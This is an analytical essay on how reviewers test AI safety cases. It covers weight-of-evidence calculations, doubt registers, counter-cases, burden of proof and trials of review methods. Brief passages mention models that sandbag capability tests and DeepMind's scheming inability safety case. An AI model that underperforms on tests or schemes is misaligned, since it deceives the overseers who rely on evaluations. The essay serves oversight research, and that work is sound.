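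Finally, a team may accept a risk that nobody has estimated. For example, the developer writes, "The testers may have missed a prompting method. We accept this as a residual risk," but nobody has considered how likely this is or how much damage a break-in could do. A label like "residual risk" can mean little, as when the Nimrod team rated the fatal fire hazard "Tolerable."

Adding a numerical estimate doesn't necessarily fix this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals in its booster rockets would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown. An estimate can justify accepting a doubt only if it accounts for that doubt.

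Nobody appears to have measured how often teams close doubts badly. Nimrod and *Challenger* show that organisations sometimes dismiss serious doubts for poor reasons, but people examined those decisions closely because disasters followed, so the two cases don't show how common such decisions are. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the best ways to examine and respond to defeaters still need evaluation. One way to start would be to randomly sample closed doubts from finished cases and ask independent assessors whether the replies persuade them.

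### Testing whether the evidence answers the doubt

A simple calculation can expose some of these weak replies. The mathematician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence with a formula that grew out of his codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Like Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, Good's formula compares how likely the evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true (top of the fraction) with how likely it is if *C* is false (bottom). Good's has the advantage that the fraction directly shows how much the evidence should change someone's odds. If the fraction is 10, the odds that *C* is true become ten times higher.

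Suppose the claim is that a model is incapable of a task, and the evidence is that it failed a test. An incapable model would fail 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for lucky guesses and grading errors. The value of the failure depends on how often a *capable* model would fail:

| | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| An incapable model fails | 95% | 95% |
| A capable model fails | 5% | 50% |
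| Ratio | 19 | 1.9 |
| Good's measure (logarithm to base 10) | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| Confidence after a failure, starting from 50% | 95% | 66% |

The developer observes the same failure in both columns, and a high starting confidence can hide the difference between the tests. If the developer was already 95% sure that the model was incapable, a failure on the poor test raises this to about 97%. The final figure is high, but the test added only about two percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore judge evidence by how much it adds to confidence, not by how confident people are afterwards.

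How much it helps to repeat the poor test depends on why a capable model would fail it. If a capable model has an independent 50% chance of failing each time, five failures multiply the odds by about 25, since 1.9⁵ ≈ 25. But the 50% might instead be the chance that a fault in the test software blocks every attempt. A capable model would then fail all five tests at least half the time, so five failures could never multiply the odds by more than 2. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule from this kind of calculation. Once a team has one piece of evidence, the most useful addition is one that would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first piece. Another failure on the same faulty software would be likely even if the model were capable, so it adds little.

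An example in their newer report, with invented numbers, shows how much a flawed test oracle can weaken the evidence from a passed test. When the oracle is correct, a correct program always passes and an incorrect one passes 5% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 20. When the oracle is bad, a correct program passes 50% of the time and an incorrect one 30%, so a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. The oracle and the program both come from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. In the example, the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is right and a 2% chance if the specification is wrong.

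The measure is only as good as its estimates, and a biased developer can assume that a capable model would rarely fail. It would be better to give the test to another model that can do the task and count its failures, but sometimes no such model exists. Even if one does, the result may not apply to a model that sandbags. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any particular score a rigid requirement, and recommend trying different numbers to see which assumptions matter.

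### How small doubts add up

A team can judge each doubt sensibly and still end up with too much doubt overall. The sum-of-doubts rule puts a limit on the total. Write the doubt in a claim as the probability that it is false. If a claim rests on *n* subclaims and a side claim *W*, then:

$$\text{doubt in the claim} \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n + d_W$$

For example, suppose a team has 99% confidence in each of six subclaims and 98% confidence in the side claim. The doubts are 1% for each subclaim and 2% for the side claim, so the claim above them has up to 8% doubt:

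$$6 \times 1\% + 2\% = 8\%$$

The total reaches 8% only if no two of the seven claims are ever false together. If they are independent, it is about 7.7%. If the same problem causes all the doubts, it could be as low as 2%. The rule is useful because it holds even when nobody knows how the doubts are related.

Adding up the doubts gives a very pessimistic limit in a large argument. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim with three subclaims and a side claim, each with 99% confidence, so the total doubt is at most 4%. If each of those four claims rests on a similar set of four, the limit rises to 16%. With a third layer it is 64%, and with a fourth it reaches 100%. A team can also improve its score by deleting part of the argument, because there are then fewer doubts to add. The deletion should leave a gap in the reasoning, but a person has to notice it.

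The rule is one of the two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use, because it doesn't account for why an argument has several subclaims. Their newer report gives an example of three subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If all three must be true and nothing is known about how they are related, the rule guarantees only 55% confidence in the conclusion. But if each subclaim supports the same conclusion in a different way, and the doubts about them are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 99.7%.

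A team that wants a high confidence figure therefore has a reason to call its evidence diverse. To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby make the independence of the evidence part of the side claim, and multiply the combined confidence from the evidence by the confidence in that claim. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, which combine to give 99.5%. If the team has only 90% confidence that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, the result falls to just under 90%, which is less than testing alone gave.

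Bloomfield and Rushby also return to Barrett and colleagues' example of an AI company's seven-day response to a cyberattack. Its three stages had estimated confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the old rule guarantees no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think multiplying the confidences is correct here, because each stage assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded. The result is about 22%, which is more informative but still too low to justify relying on the plan.

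By default, Bloomfield and Rushby leave accepted doubts out of these totals, reasoning that the team has already shown them to be insignificant. Suppose a team accepts eight doubts, each with a 1% chance of making the top claim false. Together they could add up to 8% doubt, but the calculation includes none of it unless the team enters the figures. Someone needs to review the accepted doubts as a group, especially those with a common cause. If 20 test results depend on the same grading software, one large problem can be recorded as 20 small reductions in confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in recording such a shared weakness as a separate residual doubt.

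### Who may close a doubt

In Assurance 2.0, developers raise and resolve most doubts while building the case. Outside assessors can add more, and if the two sides disagree, each can write a subcase for its view. The subcases record the disagreement, but someone still has to decide it. Bloomfield and Rushby don't require the person who raised a doubt to agree before it is marked "addressed", so a developer could close a reviewer's doubt while the reviewer still objects. For any doubt that could change the decision, it would be safer to require that the reviewer or an independent assessor agree first.

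Accepting a doubt also raises the question of who has the authority to accept it. The developer's engineers may be the best people to investigate whether a test had a fault, since that is a technical matter, but whether a risk is tolerable depends on who would suffer the harm. If a model breaks into other companies' networks, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, so there is a good argument that the developer should not decide alone how much risk is tolerable.

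Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement", which records their decision and the reasons for it. The assessors may commission their own analyses. In the statement they confirm, among other things, that they have actively explored doubts, considered biases and fallacies, and identified what evidence could prove them wrong. Identifying that evidence is especially useful for accepted doubts, because it gives later readers something to watch for. For instance, the assessors could specify that a new prompting method that doubles the model's test scores would be grounds for reopening the case.

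A long register of closed doubts can save these assessors time. Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to find many of their own questions already answered. But an assessor who sees that a question is closed may not read the answer. If five of the 200 closed doubts in a register have bad answers, an assessor who checks 20 at random has only about a 41% chance of finding any of them. It would make more sense to start with the doubts that would change the decision if they were true, and to check any that the team accepted or marked "addressed" by hand.

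## Counter-cases that argue a system is unsafe

A counter-case is a separate argument against the developer's conclusion, with its own top claim, subclaims and evidence. A register of doubts, by contrast, follows the developer's argument, since each doubt concerns some part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby define a counter-case as an assurance case for the negation of the developer's top claim. People have since used the term more loosely, both for arguments that the system is unsafe (the strong form) and for arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, whether or not the system is safe (the weak form).

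### Why the weak form can succeed where the strong form fails

Suppose a developer claims that a model breaks into a test network less than once in 1,000 attempts. The evidence is 300 independent attempts, all of which failed.

For the strong form, an opponent has to show that the success rate is at least one in 1,000, but has no successful break-in as evidence. Even one success would be weak evidence, because a model exactly at the limit would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Two successes would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of two or more would be less than 4%.

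For the weak form, the opponent only needs to ask how often a worse model would produce the same results. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is five times over the limit, and its chance of failing 300 times in a row is

$$0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$$

The developer would have more than a one-in-five chance of getting this evidence even if the model were far over the limit. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row. The opponent has shown that the case doesn't justify its claim, but not whether the model is dangerous.

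An opponent who proves that the system is unsafe has also proved that the safety case is unsound, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. The developer still has to work out which premise or step was wrong.

A counter-case can argue that a system is unsafe without showing that a catastrophe is likely. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Under that threshold, an opponent only has to show that the probability is higher than 0.1%, but a probability that small is hard for either side to estimate.

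Bloomfield and Rushby write that a counter-case needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to protect against all of them. This is true of the weak form, where one bad step is enough, and of the strong form when the developer has made an absolute claim, such as "the model cannot break in". If the claim is about a rate, as in the example, one break-in may not be enough.

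### How a counter-case differs from other criticism

A defeater targets one part of an argument, whereas a counter-case can combine several doubts that would not be decisive separately. A developer might reasonably accept that the tests were few, that the testers lacked some tools and that the grading was imperfect, treating each as a small residual risk. An opponent can argue that these flaws all make the same test results look better than they are. One of the three counter-cases in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* relies on such a combination.

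In a red-team exercise, people attack the system and report what happened. A successful attack supports a strong counter-case, while a failed one is usually cited as evidence in the safety case. Either way, somebody still has to argue what the result means for the system in use.

A critical review can be just a list of findings, but a counter-case needs a conclusion and an argument supporting it, so other people can look for defeaters in the counter-case too. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did both. They went through its argument element by element and listed defeaters, and separately brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

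Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing the first draft of a counter-case by reversing the safety case. Doubts that the developer has dealt with become claims, and the developer's claims become things to doubt. For example, "the tests represent the task" becomes "the tests do not represent the task". An opponent who has evidence for this reversed claim has almost finished the weak form of the counter-case. The strong form also needs positive evidence of danger, because a model may be harmless even if the tests were bad.

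### From risk cases to counter-cases

After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Later proposals keep the safety case and add a counter-case as a second document. The DeepMind reviewers credit this suggestion to *CAE Mini-Guide 7: Review and Challenge*, which Bloomfield, Chozos and Sketsiou published in April 2020. In a paper from the same month, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a different team write the counter-case, and say they still have to evaluate how useful counter-cases are.

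Clymer and colleagues brought the idea to AI. They worry that a developer will leave an important threat out of its safety case and that the people evaluating the case won't notice. They therefore recommend that regulators also review a risk case from a third-party red team, putting the AI system "on trial". The two sides would ideally answer each other several times and meet in person before the evaluators decide.

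Their model for these meetings is the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts hold formal votes. Members of the public can often take part, and discussions that involve no sensitive intellectual property go on the public record. The committees are a good precedent for open deliberation but a weaker one for counter-cases, because the experts are there to judge the evidence, not to argue against approval.

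Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were never meant to complement safety cases. They are right about the history, so Clymer and colleagues can't claim a record of success in British defence. But the ministry rejected risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, which is weak evidence about their value as a second document by a different author. The recommendation has had some influence, and Feakins and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, cites it.

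By 2026, a team of outside reviewers had written three counter-cases to DeepMind's published AI safety case. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, but all three counter-cases take the weak form.

### Whether an opposing case helps

The argument for commissioning a counter-case depends on three premises: authors can't fully correct their own bias, an opponent searches differently, and the decision-maker can usefully compare the two cases.

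The premise about bias is plausible, but it also applies to opponents. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is unsafe will tend to collect reasons for that conclusion and overlook reasons against it. A counter-case therefore adds a bias in the other direction, which is useful only if somebody then checks both arguments.

An engineer assigned to argue that a system is unsafe may put in little effort if she privately thinks it is safe, and colleagues may ignore her objections because they know she was told to make them. A staff member who already has doubts about the system is probably a better choice than a volunteer who has none.

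An opponent will probably search differently, because someone who starts from a particular harm looks for ways it could happen. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders analyse the risks before reading the developer's analysis, and that each reviewer work alone before the group discussion. Otherwise they may absorb the developer's assumptions or one another's.

However, an opponent who knows little about the system may search in the wrong places. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a totally independent counter-case could have a completely different structure from the safety case and produce irrelevant doubts. Outsiders also see less of the evidence. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. They never saw a system model or hazard analysis, if these existed, and spent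 time building their own.

An outsider can find a gap in a published argument by reading it, but usually needs access to the model to show that the model is dangerous. This makes weak counter-cases easier for outsiders to make. Their lack of access also limits what a weak counter-case can prove, because the developer may have unpublished evidence that fills the gap. The DeepMind reviewers want developers to say when such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

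This work takes a lot of time. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on the DeepMind review, which included more than the counter-cases. That is roughly four person-months for a single round of criticism. If a developer released a new model every two months, a review like this would finish after the next model was out.

Opponents could save time by stopping early. The DeepMind reviewers say that, with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case over problems they found near the start, and asked for the missing information before going on. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into risk cases as into safety cases, and suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations. That much effort is probably more than the weak form needs, since one unanswered gap is enough, but it may be too little for the strong form if the opponent has to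 design and run new tests.

The most doubtful premise is that a decision-maker can compare the safety case with the counter-case. If a counter-case that is weak overall shows that one necessary step fails, the safety case fails too, however good its other steps are. A decision-maker who averages the two cases, or asks which is more persuasive overall, can easily miss this.

Putting the cases side by side can also create a false balance, because a poor counter-case may make a well-supported claim look disputed. A weak counter-case can also mislead in the developer's favour if the developer commissions it, answers it easily and then presents the safety case as having survived a serious challenge.

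A decision-maker can reduce both risks by finding the specific claim on which the cases disagree. In Assurance 2.0, for example, someone could attach the counter-case to that claim as a defeater, with the opponent's argument as its subcase. Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, the outcome then depends on whether that subcase is sound. In the network example, both sides accept that the model failed 300 times and disagree only about whether 300 attempts are enough, which anyone can calculate. A dispute about whether human employees would notice a model's misbehaviour will be harder to settle, but the decision-maker will at least know that the decision depends on it.

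### Who should write a counter-case, and when

The choice of author is mostly a trade-off between independence and access.

| Author | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the company | Can see unpublished evidence and start early | Works for the company that wants to release the model |
| An outside firm that the developer pays | Can get access by contract | May want the next contract |
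| Experts whom a regulator funds | Don't depend on the developer for money | Need legal powers or the developer's agreement to see the evidence |
| Researchers acting on their own initiative | Can choose their targets and publish freely | Often see only what the developer has published |

No single author is good enough on both counts for a decision with severe consequences. It would be sensible for an internal team to write a counter-case during development and give it to outside experts, who then write their own. The outside experts would learn where to look and could see which of the internal team's objections the company had ignored. They should list the risks themselves before reading the internal counter-case, for the reason the DeepMind reviewers give.

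The best form of counter-case depends on the timing. Early in development, the weak form is trivially true because the unfinished safety case can't yet justify anything. The strong form is more useful then, because if an opponent shows that a planned feature would be dangerous, the developer can still easily change the design. Once the safety case is nearly complete, the weak form becomes informative, and the developer can respond with more tests or a narrower claim.

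A counter-case may also be useful after a system is released, because its author has already written down which assumptions looked weakest, and auditors rechecking the safety case could begin with those. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that certification end immediately if new evidence invalidates it. For example, users may discover new ways to get around a model's safeguards, or the model may learn things during use that make it more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues similarly want a way to investigate new threats quickly after deployment, starting with the most significant.

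### The burden of proof

Often neither the developer's safety case nor the opponent's counter-case will be convincing. The decision then depends on which side has the burden of proof.

In the British nuclear industry, the operator bears the burden of proof. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case "to demonstrate safety of its operations". Assurance 2.0 has a similar default, since an open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. If the developer bears the burden, a successful counter-case of the weak form is enough to block approval.

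The comparison with a trial could mislead people. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and the defendant goes free if the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator treated an AI system the same way, the developer could release it unless an opponent proved it was dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend only that evaluators consider both the safety case and the counter-case, which leaves open what should happen when neither succeeds.

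In the network example, suppose the opponent has the burden of proof and needs at least two successful break-ins in the 300 attempts to show that the model is over the limit. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts would still be released about 56% of the time. The developer would also have a reason to run fewer tests, because that would make the opponent's case harder to prove.

If the burden of proof is on the developer, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. The model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would almost never pass. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the limit, would still succeed at least once in those 3,000 attempts about 26% of the time. The developer would then have to run more tests or delay the release.

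It makes sense to accept this drawback for severe harms, especially because the developer has the model, the test records and the money for more tests. But the opponent should have some burden too. Assurance 2.0 counts even a vague doubt by default, which works when colleagues are trying to improve a draft but would give a hostile outsider a veto. A fairer rule would require the opponent to identify a specific claim and give a credible reason to doubt it. The developer would then have to answer. If the developer has withheld the relevant evidence, a fairly weak reason should be enough.

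The same division could apply to a system already in use. Under Clymer and colleagues' proposal, an auditor who wants to end a certification needs evidence that the safety case no longer holds. That is the weak form, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for proof that the system is dangerous.

A burden of proof also needs someone who can enforce it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how regulators could use safety cases to check compliance and how developers could use them for internal decisions, such as whether to deploy a system. In an internal decision, the company that has to meet the burden also decides whether it has met it, so an opponent with a sound weak counter-case may still be unable to stop the release.

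## Evidence on whether these methods improve review

A new review method might help reviewers find more real flaws in a safety case, raise fewer false alarms, or make better decisions about whether to approve the system. The systems they approve might also be safer, which matters most but is the hardest to measure. Suppose 1% of systems approved after ordinary review later have a serious accident, and a better method would halve that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 4,700 systems approved under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

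Nobody appears to have attempted this for defeaters or counter-cases. Most of the published evidence is about flaws found, with a little about false alarms, almost none about decisions and none about accidents. Most of it comes from people who use or sell the methods.

### The problems BlackBerry QNX had missed

BlackBerry QNX sells an operating system that manufacturers use in cars and other safety-critical products. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes how the company prepared six assurance cases for the system between 2010 and 2016, and wrote each one twice. One version used GSN and was for the external auditors, who expected that format. The other used a Bayesian network and was meant to convince the company's own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors.

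For the 2018 certification, the engineers combined GSN with eliminative induction and found more than twenty problems they had previously missed. They fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others needed slower changes to company processes, so the company sent thirteen "concession requests" to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, the company admitted a problem in following the automotive safety standard and set out a plan to fix it.

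One of the problems involved static analysis checks, whose results programmers at the company have to publish whenever they submit a code change for review. While preparing the earlier cases, engineers had asked whether people followed this rule, and both the programmers and an audit of random review requests indicated that they did. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when people had *not* followed it. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, its author didn't always publish new results with the revised version. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

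Hobbs gives two more examples. The company did not always send customers its list of safety-related bugs on time. Its fault injection tests, in which engineers introduce errors to see how the system responds, did not fully represent the random errors that happen in real use.

It is hard to tell how much of this success was due to eliminative argumentation. Hobbs concedes that audits could have found all three problems without it, although they hadn't. He gives much of the credit to the reversed question, which an auditor could ask without drawing any defeaters. The Bayesian networks support this explanation, because engineers could already express doubt in them and had still missed the problems.

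The comparison with earlier years has other weaknesses. The engineers were examining the product for at least the seventh time, and may have tried harder because the method was new. Some of the problems may also have arisen after the 2016 case. Hobbs doesn't report how long the work took or how many doubts the engineers raised, but they must have raised more than forty, because he says they eliminated most of them.

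Hobbs works for the company and had already published his criticism of confirmation bias in safety cases, so he probably hoped the method would succeed. But a supplier has little to gain from announcing that it had overlooked twenty problems in a certified product, which makes the count more believable. This is good evidence that the engineers found real problems and that the company acted on them, but much weaker evidence that they needed the whole method to do so.

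### Seven industrial cases and a particle collider

Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian consultancy that writes and assesses safety cases, has produced most of the other field reports. In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of the firm described using eliminative argumentation on seven industrial systems. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Four of the arguments were for automotive systems, two for rail and one for industrial control, and they ranged from 14 to 513 nodes (boxes in the diagram). Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped with independent assessment, but they presented their lessons informally and did not publish the complete cases. Greater confidence is also not an improvement by itself, since the Nimrod team was confident in its flawed safety case.

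Viger and colleagues tried to be more systematic. Three engineers from the firm and a doctoral student used public documents to write the case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. The case took 91.9 workdays to write and had 506 nodes, including 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts then checked the defeaters and edited the argument.

After this check, 94 of the 105 defeaters concerned dangers that the documents covered at least partly, and one was irrelevant. The other ten, about one for every nine workdays, were relevant but not detailed in the documents. Viger and colleagues treat these ten as the main evidence that the method is useful. However, a danger can be missing from public documents and still be familiar to the people who run the machine. Viger and colleagues report no change to the collider resulting from the ten defeaters. When they proposed performance indicators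 based on the argument, CERN replied that it already tracked them.

They also report a precision of 1, meaning no false alarms, and a recall of 0.94, meaning that they found 94% of the relevant doubts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{102}{102 + 6} \approx 0.94$$

The 102 are defeaters that the team called relevant and CERN confirmed. The six are relevant defeaters that the team had dismissed, written down as claims or left out. But CERN's experts looked for missing defeaters by reading the team's argument, so the calculation excludes any that neither group thought of. The precision score is also generous, because it counts a defeater as correct if the experts thought it relevant, even if the documents already answered it completely.

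Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. It would be more useful to compare the results with what the same engineers could have found in 92 days using another method, but Viger and colleagues say this was outside the scope of their study. The engineers also had a head start, because the firm had audited parts of the system for CERN between 2009 and 2012.

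One of their observations suggests how defeaters might help. Different engineers wrote the branches for different subsystems, and in joint meetings they found six places where one branch depended on another, all underneath defeaters. For example, the equipment that absorbs the beam can do so safely only if the beam has its normal density, which a different subsystem monitors. Someone who writes "unless the beam is abnormal" has a reason to ask who checks the beam. But much of an eliminative argument sits underneath defeaters anyway, so finding all six there is weaker evidence than it seems.

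The collider case appears in several publications, which could make the evidence look larger than it is. Millet, Diemert and colleagues described a 509-node version in an earlier experience report. Rees's *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation* considers the same system alongside other methods of assessing risk. Researchers also used the case to test how well language models find defeaters.

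Interviews are less partisan but measure only opinions. The nine practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) generally found safety cases helpful for communicating across disciplines, but complained about poor tools, poor integration with their other work and a shortage of experienced people. They were discussing safety cases in general, so their answers don't show whether defeaters add anything. Diemert writes in his dissertation that researchers still know little about how far practitioners have adopted methods for assessing confidence in safety cases.

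The table ranks the field evidence by how directly it bears on review.

| Evidence | What it measures | Comparison | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry QNX | Real problems found, and some of the company's responses | The company's own earlier cases | An employee |
| Collider case | Relevant doubts, including ten not detailed in public documents | None | Staff of a firm that sells the method, with academics and CERN staff |
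| Seven industrial cases | Authors' impressions | None | Staff of the same firm |
| Practitioner interviews | Opinions of safety cases in general | None | Researchers |

### The lack of controlled experiments

No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned safety case reviewers to work with or without defeaters, though one may exist, since this literature is spread over many industries. Viger and colleagues found only a handful of works on how well any method of developing assurance cases performs in practice. They also note that the report introducing eliminative argumentation demonstrated it on three artificial examples of about 30 nodes each.

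In a related experiment, Cyra and colleagues asked 31 master's students in information technology to judge arguments, to check their rules for combining confidence in an argument's separate parts. The rules matched the students' judgements about as well as those judgements matched one another. This is useful for designing such formulas, but the students were not looking for flaws. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case compared a first reading with a structured review, but this was one team reviewing one case.

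### Experiments on dissent and considering the opposite

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on similar techniques, although not with safety cases. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one with results on each side. People tend to think more highly of the study that agrees with them. Asking participants to be as objective as possible did not remove this bias, but it largely disappeared when they were asked to consider whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In a second experiment, prompting people to consider the opposite also led them to ask less one-sided questions when trying to learn about somebody's personality.

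Lord and colleagues' result probably transfers fairly well to the simplest part of these methods. The technique they tested resembles the reversed question at BlackBerry QNX, and a reviewer of an inability argument could easily use it by asking, "Would I trust these tests if the model had passed them?" The result provides less support for diagrams, defeater types and rules for closing doubts, because the participants used none of them. The study measured bias, and a less biased reviewer who knows little about AI testing may still miss a technical flaw.

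Research on devil's advocacy is closer to counter-cases. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies of business and planning decisions found that people decided better after hearing a devil's advocate criticise a plan than after hearing only expert advice. It found no clear advantage over expert advice for dialectical inquiry, in which someone also develops an opposing plan from contrary assumptions. By analogy, a weak counter-case, which attacks the developer's argument, might help more than a strong one, which presents its own. The analogy is loose because a strong counter-case can include new evidence of danger, such as a successful break-in, while laboratory participants usually have only the material they receive.

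Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better ideas than groups with a member playing devil's advocate. This supports choosing someone who already doubts the system to write the counter-case. However, people talking face to face can see whether a dissenter means it, while readers of a written counter-case may not know or care what its author believes. Another limit is that the study measured ideas, which a safety reviewer would still have to check.

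The most discouraging results come from studies of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the technique that most resembles eliminative argumentation. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations of an event, checks every piece of evidence against each, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

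These analysts were professionals using a formal procedure, so they are a better guide than students to how safety case reviewers behave. But they worked alone on a short task, whereas a safety team can argue about a doubt for weeks and run new tests. The studies show that a sensible procedure for resisting confirmation bias can work less well than expected when tested. They don't show that eliminative argumentation fails, since nobody seems to have tested it in this way.

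### Safety work that reassures without finding anything

A method that finds few flaws can do harm if it makes people feel safer. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term probative blindness for safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. They look for a specific activity that people expected to reveal something about safety, but that did not change decision-makers' beliefs.

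One of their four case studies is the Boeing 787. In 2006 the battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales used this conclusion in its risk assessment, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration's reviewers did not find the mistake. According to the assessment, a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed in the aircraft's first 52,000 flight hours. Each review had increased confidence in a conclusion that depended on a single documented test.

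A defeater such as "Unless the nail test does not represent a real short circuit" might have helped here. In another of the case studies, people had doubts but directed them at the wrong evidence. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the crew tested whether the cement in the well was holding. Pressure rose in the pipe when it should have stayed constant. The crew decided this was a "bladder effect", caused by surrounding pressure squeezing the pipe, and changed the test until they got a result they could accept. In Goodenough and colleagues' terms, they had raised an undercutting defeater against evidence of danger. People can use defeaters to dismiss bad news as easily as to question good news, so reviewers also need to check whether a team examines both with equal care.

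Writing doubts down can cause people to lose track of them. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, which brought many inexperienced installers into the industry. Officials and industry representatives discussed training and the risk of electrocution, but after several workshops the programme's final risk register left out training, competence and workplace safety. Four installers died, and all four deaths involved a lack of training and supervision. A defeater register could fail in the same way if a team shortens a specific worry into something bland or moves it to somebody else's list.

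Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe and difficulty responding to any problem the work reveals. A team that lists defeaters a week before a planned release could easily meet both of these conditions. Rae and Alexander present the conditions as cautious hypotheses because they selected well-documented disasters and judged them in hindsight. They did not compare the disasters with similar projects that went well.

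The concept is also hard to apply before an accident. A careful review of a safe system and a useless review of a dangerous one may both leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, and both can produce a confident team and a long list of doubts marked as resolved. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving reviewers a case with known flaws.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could start with a realistic safety case for an AI model and plant 12 flaws in it, such as a grading error in the test logs or a side claim that leaves out an obvious threat. The people who plant the flaws should not write the instructions for reviewers. The researchers would then randomly assign reviewers to one of three groups:

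- **Plain checklist:** Reviewers answer ordinary questions, such as "Do the tests represent the task?"
- **Reversed checklist:** Reviewers answer the same questions the other way round, such as "How might the tests fail to represent the task?"
- **Defeaters:** Reviewers use the reversed checklist, attach each doubt to the argument and work out which claims it affects.

The reversed checklist would show whether BlackBerry QNX's engineers needed defeaters or only a better question, which the field reports can't show. Every group should have the same total time, including training. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) describes challenging arguments by hand as labour-intensive and error-prone, so a method that finds more flaws only because it takes twice as long may not be worth using.

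The number of reviewers needed depends on how much they vary and how small a difference matters. Write σ for the standard deviation in the number of flaws that reviewers find, and δ for the smallest difference between two groups that would be worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

reviewers. If σ is 2 flaws and δ is 1.5, that is 28 per group, or 84 altogether. Experienced reviewers are scarce, so it would be tempting to use students. But Lehner and colleagues' results suggest that novices and professionals can respond differently to the same technique, so a trial on students might not settle much.

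Experts who don't know which group raised a doubt should judge whether it is valid. This would let them count false alarms and credit reviewers for finding real flaws that nobody had planted.

To measure decisions, the researchers could add a fatal flaw to half of the copies and ask every reviewer whether to approve the system. They need both versions because a method that makes people reject everything would look perfect on the flawed one. Suppose the results were:

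| Method | Rejected the fatally flawed case | Rejected the other case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checklist | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Defeaters | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

In this invented example, reviewers using defeaters would stop more bad systems but would be worse at telling bad systems from acceptable ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to approve a bad system compared with rejecting an acceptable one. Detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 90% would take about 29 reviewers for each combination of method and version, or 174 for three methods and two versions. A smaller first trial could measure only flaws found and false alarms.

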